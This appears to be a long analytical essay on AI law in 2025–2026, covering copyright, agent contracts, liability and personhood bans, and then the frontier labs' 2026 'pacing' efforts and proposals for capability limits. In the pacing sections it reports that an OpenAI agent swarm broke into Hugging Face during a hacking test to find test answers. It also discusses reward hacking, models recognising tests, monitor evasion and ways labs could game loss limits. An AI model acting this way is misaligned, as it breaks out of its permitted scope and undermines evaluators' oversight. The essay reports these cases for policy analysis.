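Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in the same week of June 2025. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic to train on books it had acquired lawfully, but not to build a central library from pirated copies. Judge Chhabria found for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that a flood of competing AI-written works might defeat the fair use defence in a better-prepared case. Alsup had compared that worry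 to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because one person with a model can produce far more competing work than pupils could.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The payment came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. American law generally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the copying is wilful, so losing at trial could have cost from $375 million to $75 billion. The settlement covered past copying and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. It also meant that no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling.

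On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, holding that ROSS Intelligence's use of headnotes from the legal database Westlaw was not fair use. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law. ROSS had built a search tool that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, a much simpler system than a generative model. After Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused ROSS a licence, a contractor used thousands of the headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, three of the four fair use factors counted against ROSS. It had copied the headnotes to build a replacement for Westlaw, and could have used the opinions themselves, which are free to copy.

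The court also counted harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. This is somewhat circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its copying is not fair use. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost training fees. The rulings may be compatible, since ROSS's copying was hardly transformative, but publishers will cite the Third Circuit's reasoning against other developers.

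The decision does not settle the larger cases. The judges distinguished generative AI, which produces new text or images, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (*Headnote to Self*, National Law Review). The combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. Owners of online material are also suing the firms that collect it. In December a New York judge allowed most of Reddit's suit against Oxylabs, which allegedly scraped data for the AI company Perplexity (Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*).

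### Works with no human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with the US Copyright Office, naming his AI system as its only author. The Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which gives copyright first to the author, but a machine cannot own property. The Act also usually sets the length of copyright at the author's life plus 70 years, and it mentions the author's heirs and signature. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

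Because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked alone, the court did not decide how much a person must contribute. In a January 2025 report, the Office said that prompts alone usually give a person too little control over the result to qualify it for copyright. Copyright still covers whatever a person writes, selects, arranges or alters. If someone writes 50 pages of a 200-page handbook and an AI writes the rest, anybody may copy the other 150 pages, although the arrangement of the whole may have some protection.

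AI output may have no copyright owner, not even the AI's developer. Developers' contracts commonly give users all rights in the output, but a contract cannot transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. A company still owns what it earns from AI-written code, and it can keep the code secret or make customers agree not to copy it. The lack of copyright matters most for things that people can copy as soon as they see them, such as pictures and articles.

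Other countries have treated copyright in computer-generated work differently. In 2023 a court in Beijing gave a user copyright in an AI-generated image because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. A British statute of 1988 treated the author of a computer-generated work as the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it.

### Contracts that agents make

Whether software can make a contract is an older, mostly settled question. Nearly every American state has adopted a 1999 model law under which two programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no person looks at the terms. A Canadian tribunal applied a similar idea in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and made the airline pay.

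Mistakes are harder for contract law to handle. In a case that reached Singapore's highest court in 2020, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. A court can undo a bargain if one side knew that the other was making a mistake, but programs have no knowledge of their own. The judges therefore considered what the programmer had in mind when writing the software, found no intention to exploit a mistake, and upheld the trades. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is much less helpful for an AI agent that chooses its own strategy, because its developer may never have imagined that strategy.

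The law also treats an AI agent differently from a human one. If an employee buys something without authority, the employer can sometimes refuse to pay, and the seller may have a claim against the employee. An AI has no money of its own and no one can sue it, so users will probably have to pay for more of its unauthorised purchases.

The best-known dispute, between Amazon and Perplexity, is about access to a website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI off the site. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity chose not to send the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws and won a temporary ban in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the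 western states, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026.

The outcome depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back directions for using the site, but only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, since the assistant was "a tool, not a person" (opinion quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A court might treat an agent that browses from its developer's own servers differently, and the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds.

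They also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that if sites ban agents in their terms, users may break a contract whenever they send an agent to a site without checking its terms.

Amazon soon turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, and showed users a message about the conditions they had agreed to. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December a judge narrowed that complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The same assistant may therefore be lawful on one device and unlawful on another.

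### Who pays for harm

Somebody harmed by an AI can usually bring either a fault claim or a product claim. In a fault claim, the victim has to prove that somebody was careless, while in a product claim, the victim only has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends product liability to software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A maker remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by what a system learns after sale while the maker still controls it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

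The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. Free open-source software is exempt if its authors supply it outside any commercial activity, though a company that builds it into a product is liable for the product.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped some of the people left out, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on 27 sets of national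 rules.

In the United States, liability is mostly state law. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it. American courts have not agreed on whether software counts as a product, so a victim may have to prove carelessness in one state but not in another.

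### Could an AI own property?

All these rules lead back to a person or a company, because no American state treats an AI as a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties. Several legislatures want to keep it that way. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood, declare that it is not conscious, or both, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Four states have passed laws, which differ more than that count suggests:

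| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, natural features and objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Gives a general definition of "person" |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law |

AI Frontiers counts all four as bans. But Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it. Utah's law is the broadest because it defines legal personhood to include the rights of bodies such as companies. The law would rule out even the limited property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

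An Ohio bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors and managers, and would assign any assets an AI generates to the person responsible for it. As of November, it had not become law, and Ohio's lawmakers seemed unlikely to pass any AI rules before the end of the year (Trau, 2026, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*). Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

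The sponsors' reasons vary. Idaho's bill was mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, though its sponsor also warned of brothels staffed by robots. Ohio's sponsor believes that only humans are made in God's image. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies should not be able to blame it for accidents. His worry about blame is reasonable, but California addressed it with a single rule about defences, without deciding what an AI might own.

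These laws are an odd case of institutions keeping up with AI. Idaho passed its ban before ChatGPT existed, and before any AI could have used the rights it was denied. The bans burden nobody at present, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found almost no organised opposition to them. They do stop judges from gradually working out a limited status for AI, as judges have done in other parts of the law. The Regulatory Review argues that such laws close the question permanently, but that seems too strong, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute.

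### Trusts and companies

A person can set assets aside for an AI even where the AI cannot own anything. Suppose a donor leaves $1 million to keep a particular AI running. The AI cannot be an ordinary beneficiary, because it could not sue a trustee who spent the money on something else. Many American states instead allow trusts for a purpose, much as they allow trusts for the care of a pet. A human or corporate trustee owns the money, and the AI depends on that trustee to spend it as intended and on another person to go to court if the trustee does not. Some states end these trusts after 21 years.

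A company gives an AI more practical control. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Limited liability companies (LLCs) have looser rules, and their owners can agree to follow a program's decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that the last human owner could then withdraw, leaving the program to run an LLC with no owners. But many state laws dissolve an LLC after 90 days without owners, and it is doubtful whether a founding agreement can override this.

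AI Frontiers notes that the bans already in force do not address who may run a company. Ohio's bill would do so by voiding the appointment of an AI as a manager, but a company could comply by appointing a human manager who approved everything an AI suggested. An AI directing a company with $100 million in this way would have far more economic power than one with $1,000 in its own name. The bans therefore do little about the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people remain the formal owners, but they do prevent the slow build-up of AI savings that Assadi hopes would give AIs a stake in the property system.

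### An agent that buys, builds and breaks something

A hypothetical case shows how the rules apply together. In 2027 Lena, the sole owner and employee of a Californian company, tells an AI agent to make an app that controls garden sprinklers. The agent pays $2,000 for plant-care guides on a website whose terms forbid agents. The seller had copied the guides from a publisher that has its own gardening app. The agent trains a small model on the guides, writes the app and puts it on sale. A fault leaves valves open all night, which floods a family's basement in Germany and destroys $60,000 of plants at a Californian nursery.

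| Event | Likely result | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the guides | The company must pay for them | Well settled |
| The agent ignores the website's terms | The company has broken a contract, if the terms are binding | Courts are still deciding when the agent's developer is liable too |
| The agent trains a model on the guides | The company and the seller owe the publisher damages | Fairly likely if Californian courts follow the ROSS ruling, since the apps compete |
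| The agent writes the app | Nobody has copyright in what the AI wrote alone | Settled, except for how much Lena's own changes count |
| The basement floods | The company pays, even if nobody was careless | Clear on paper, but the EU rules are new |
| The nursery loses its plants | The company pays if the app counts as a defective product or Lena was careless | Open to argument |

Lena cannot defend herself in California by saying that the agent acted alone. She might not have known about the terms, the copying or the fault, but that is no defence to the copyright claim or the German family's claim. The agent's developer might share liability if its own product was defective. To prove that, the victims would need records that the developer holds.

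Victims may also win their case and still not be paid in full. If the company has $40,000 and the nursery is its only creditor, the nursery recovers two-thirds of its loss. Limited liability protects Lena's own savings unless a court finds that she abused the company form. An agent could cheaply set up many such companies, one for each risky product. Ohio's bill addresses part of this problem by letting victims seek compensation from the people behind a company if those people deliberately left it short of money.

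### What courts can settle, and what they cannot

Judges can fill several of the gaps in Lena's case without new legislation. They can decide when training is fair use, how much editing makes a person an author, whether an app is a product, and whose mistake undoes a contract. Courts have answered similar questions before, and a ruling on one app can guide decisions about others.

Courts can be slow. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and the appeals ruling came six years later, when ROSS was no longer operating. Amazon's case reached an appeals court in nine months because Amazon had asked for an urgent order, but that court decided only whether the temporary ban could stand under two hacking laws. Courts also have to wait until somebody suffers a loss and can afford to sue. Few people will hire a lawyer over a $300 purchase that went wrong, even if many others have the same problem.

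Other gaps need a legislature. A judge cannot set up a register showing who is behind each agent, create a fund for victims of insolvent companies, or require every company that runs agents to carry insurance. In the EU, national courts can stretch their own rules on evidence, but only new legislation could give rejected job applicants the same help in all 27 countries. If AIs are ever to own property, a legislature would also have to decide who represents them in court, what taxes they owe and what happens to their assets when somebody deletes or copies them, because a judge deciding one lawsuit is badly placed to settle all these questions.

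### How competition between developers affects the law

When there are many developers, courts consider the same question under different facts. In Anthropic's case, the court distinguished bought books from pirated ones. The ROSS case involved a tool that was not generative AI. The Ninth Circuit was able to distinguish a user from a supplier because of how Comet was designed. A single dominant developer could have settled every suit before an appeal, but when Anthropic settled, courts still had the disputes with OpenAI and Microsoft to decide.

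Competition also creates a market for training material, which can change the law. If nine of ten developers each pay a newspaper $5 million a year for its archive, the tenth will find it hard to claim, under the Third Circuit's reasoning, that copying the archive without paying doesn't reduce the newspaper's sales. Each developer that buys a licence, perhaps only to avoid a lawsuit, weakens its rivals' defence. Large developers can bear the expense of licences more easily than small ones, as large mill owners could with factory inspection.

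The drawback is that courts reach different answers. Within a week in November 2025, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while a court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The facts and statutes differed, but a company selling in both countries has to comply with the law in each. A large developer can hire lawyers in each country or train separate models, but a small one may have to stay out of the stricter country, which would leave fewer developers competing there.

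## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

Courts and legislatures mostly react to the pace that developers set. In 2026 the leading developers began discussing whether to limit that pace themselves, an idea they call pacing. If close competitors can do this, progress could stay gradual even when the technology would allow much faster progress.

### From a staff statement to a White House accord

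The attempt began in July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

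The signatories wanted it to be possible to slow AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Some had doubts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

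On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow down now for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that during an internal hacking test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently because they had concluded that the test answers might be there. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

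Amodei's rivals agreed surprisingly quickly. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m., Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed pacing at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

President Trump did not want one. His administration favoured light regulation so that American companies would stay ahead of China, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* listed his resistance among the main obstacles. On 29 September he instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".)

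The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". Microsoft and Amazon build their own models, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'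 accord*.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

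### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan is more demanding than the accord. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, including an office, a badge and a company laptop. The evaluators would inspect training methods as well as finished models, and would report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Without the evaluators, no company could be confident that its rivals were keeping their promises.

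The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because some of this coordination might be illegal. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei ranks the possible agreements from easiest to hardest:

| Possible agreement | What governments would have to accept |
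|---|---|
| Ban on a few dangerous uses | Nobody uses AI to make biological weapons or lets users do so |
| Tests before release | Developers check models for cyber and biological risks, perhaps under a global standards body |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | AI may improve its successors only at a restricted rate |
| Full pacing or a pause | Every participant substantially limits its overall rate of AI development |

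Each agreement is harder to reach than the one before, partly because it requires governments to give up more and compliance is harder to verify. A government can ban AI-designed weapons without giving up anything it wants to sell. It would need to know what happens inside a rival's laboratories to verify that the rival was obeying a speed limit. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

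China and the United States have started with something easier than any of these agreements, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up in September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. Amodei welcomed the move in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not restrict what either may build.

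### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic has acted on the first step, and its outside evaluators have begun work. OpenAI has made the same commitment. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are not granting the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives a sceptical account of two further measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and alignment work first. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier company.

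| Area | Done by early December | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Work has begun at Anthropic | Access like an employee's; auditors at all six companies by 31 December |
| Training | Anthropic says it postponed one run | A start in January, if the work on security and alignment is ready |
| Using new models for research | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone |
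| Sharing data | OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss records | A measure that works across companies |
| Common limit on capability | None | OpenAI's proposal, without a figure or a date |
| Agreement with China | Steps towards an incident hotline | Amodei's four kinds of agreement |

Only the second and third rows involve a slowdown, and both concern one company, Anthropic. According to Amodei, AI was already starting to speed up the development of its successors there. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

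This does not prove the promises are empty. Twelve weeks is a short time to set up audits, and models released in the autumn were probably well into development by September. The January deadlines will be a better test, although a company could meet all of them without slowing down.

### What should a limit measure?

A common limit needs a number that every company can calculate. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure on which lower is better. Under his plan, developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they reached a milestone in safety research, such as a better way to monitor AI than reading its written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

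Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his own company's loss record, but objected that loss describes a model after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks and can make it far more capable without lowering its loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The index is Anthropic's combined benchmark score, on which higher is better.

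| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. At the pace of Anthropic's models before October 2025, a 12-point gain took more than nine months. A limit of 140 on the index would instead have allowed GPT-4.5 and blocked both o1 and o3.

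Kaplan also worries that developers under a loss limit might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach an agent to chase a score by any means, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models show less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones, so a limit that kept base models weak might make the final systems less safe. That evidence is uncertain because more capable models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

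Developers could cheat, too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A company could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every Z, so its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one. For some unusual training methods, it may also be unclear what counts as cheating.

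The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss does not reflect later training, and had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and says he wants to work on shared measures. He would combine benchmark scores taken after training with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside audits. He would also have companies wait before using new models internally.

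A limit that applied both measures would have caught GPT-4.5 by its loss and o1 and o3 by their index scores. Loss may also be a better guide now than when OpenAI built those four models, because pretraining has since sped up.

Comparing companies is a more practical problem. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two published curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, and Pachocki suggested neither a first value nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

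### Cheating and checking

Even with a perfect measure, each company would gain by carrying on while the others slowed down, as race models predict. Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and, by doing so, probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

The temptation to cheat can also grow while everyone complies. Larsen and colleagues point out that if a limit covers only the models companies train, their researchers will keep finding better methods that they aren't yet allowed to use. A company that broke the limit after a year could apply a year's worth of saved ideas at once. Thieves could also pass these ideas to a rival outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on pretraining methods too, though they favour Pachocki's proposal even without this limit.

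Checking for cheating requires evaluators to see a company's most valuable secrets. When Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment, it said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Such information is worth more to rivals the closer they are, so competition makes companies less willing to allow the inspections that an agreement between them would require.

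Outsiders can confirm little about Anthropic's own pause. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also decides what counts as capability research, which has to wait 14 days, and what counts as safety research, which does not. The one piece of outside support is that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

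If companies gave them access, evaluators could check when a training run began without publishing anything about how the new model works. That would be enough to enforce a delay, but evaluators would have to understand research methods to enforce a limit on them.

### Would a slowdown be legal?

Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from making deals that harm customers. If three car makers agreed not to sell a better engine before June, American courts would probably treat this as an illegal restraint of trade, and customers could sue for three times their losses. An agreement among AI companies to delay better models looks similar, although its purpose is safety. The companies could argue that their customers benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but relying on this argument would be a large legal risk.

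Companies can still do a lot within the law. A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic says it has. It can also let in evaluators, publish its results and ask Congress for a rule that binds everyone, which would make a private deal unnecessary. Agreeing with competitors on how to test models also carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release them.

Amodei wants the government to give frontier companies waivers for the riskier kinds of coordination. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both may be right, because they are talking about different measures. OpenAI can invite auditors immediately, but a promise to stop training a model once it reaches a certain loss, if Google stops too, is harder to distinguish from a cartel agreement.

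Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes any waiver. He objects that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules and the speed limit for everyone. Legislation would partly address his objection by giving smaller companies and the public a say, but it would take longer. Trump's preference for self-policing also makes legislation less likely soon.

### Rivals outside the agreement

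The companies that stay out of an agreement limit how much time it can add. Amodei accepts this for China, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If the leaders are three months ahead of an outsider that keeps its old pace, they gain three months before it catches up, whether they stop or only slow down. If they stop completely, the outsider catches up in three months. If they continue at half speed, it catches up in six months, during which they do three months' worth of work. At three-quarters speed, it takes a year, and they do nine months' worth.

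Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. That is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down. The real lead may be longer, because the estimate leaves out unreleased models. Followers may also slow down when leaders do, because they learn from leaders and would have less to copy. Amodei would lengthen the lead further by keeping export controls on advanced chips.

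Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this still falls far short. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, more than the American lead allows. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits of AI.

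Another difficulty is whether open-weight developers would accept a shared limit, a question raised in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Their models appeal to people mainly because anyone can use and improve them, and a developer that later joins an agreement cannot take back weights it has already made public.

### Investors and motives

Slowing down costs the companies money while they are trying to raise more from investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu, and warned that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private removes some pressure, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking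 at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it announced its delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how investors judged the delay, but they did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster. A longer pause that let a rival take Anthropic's customers would be a harder test of investors' tolerance.

Critics suspect that the leaders want to protect their position. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their plan was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks overlooks that the companies want a common rule because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But they could start slowing down without the government,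 and Anthropic has since done a little of this.

The details of a rule are better evidence than anyone's stated motives. A compulsory wait before using a new frontier model burdens the leaders most, since smaller developers have no such model to hold back. Audits and embedded evaluators burden small companies more, as factory inspection did small mills. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company interested only in protecting itself would probably ask for the opposite.

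### Do more developers make agreement harder?

Adding developers makes it less likely that all of them will comply. If each of six companies had an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement for a year, the chance that all six would keep it would be 53%. Adding Microsoft and Amazon would lower it to 43%, and with twenty companies it would be 12%. In reality the chances are linked, because one company's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat, and an endorsement can bring in rivals within hours, as it did on 12 September.

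The difficulty of slowing down together depends more on how close the developers are to one another than on how many there are. A one-year agreement can leave out a company that is three years behind, but not one that is three months behind. The claim that institutions will have time to adapt depends on developers staying close, which also makes a joint slowdown harder. If AI research begins to accelerate sharply, keeping progress gradual may therefore require giving up some of the competition that the second premise describes. This conflict doesn't arise if progress stays gradual for technical reasons, because no agreement is needed.

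A single dominant developer could slow down on its own, but nobody could force it to. Close competitors have more reason to watch one another and to complain when one of them takes risks. They also share the danger, and the head of a rival company concluded from OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face that his own company had to change.

Governments can regulate suppliers so that fewer parties have to agree to slow down. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests limiting AI companies' access to the electricity and water that data centres need. Nvidia, which signed the accord, sells chips to many of the companies that did not. A rule on chips or power could slow dozens of developers at once, including some that would never join voluntarily. Whoever set the rule could also decide which developers were able to keep competing.
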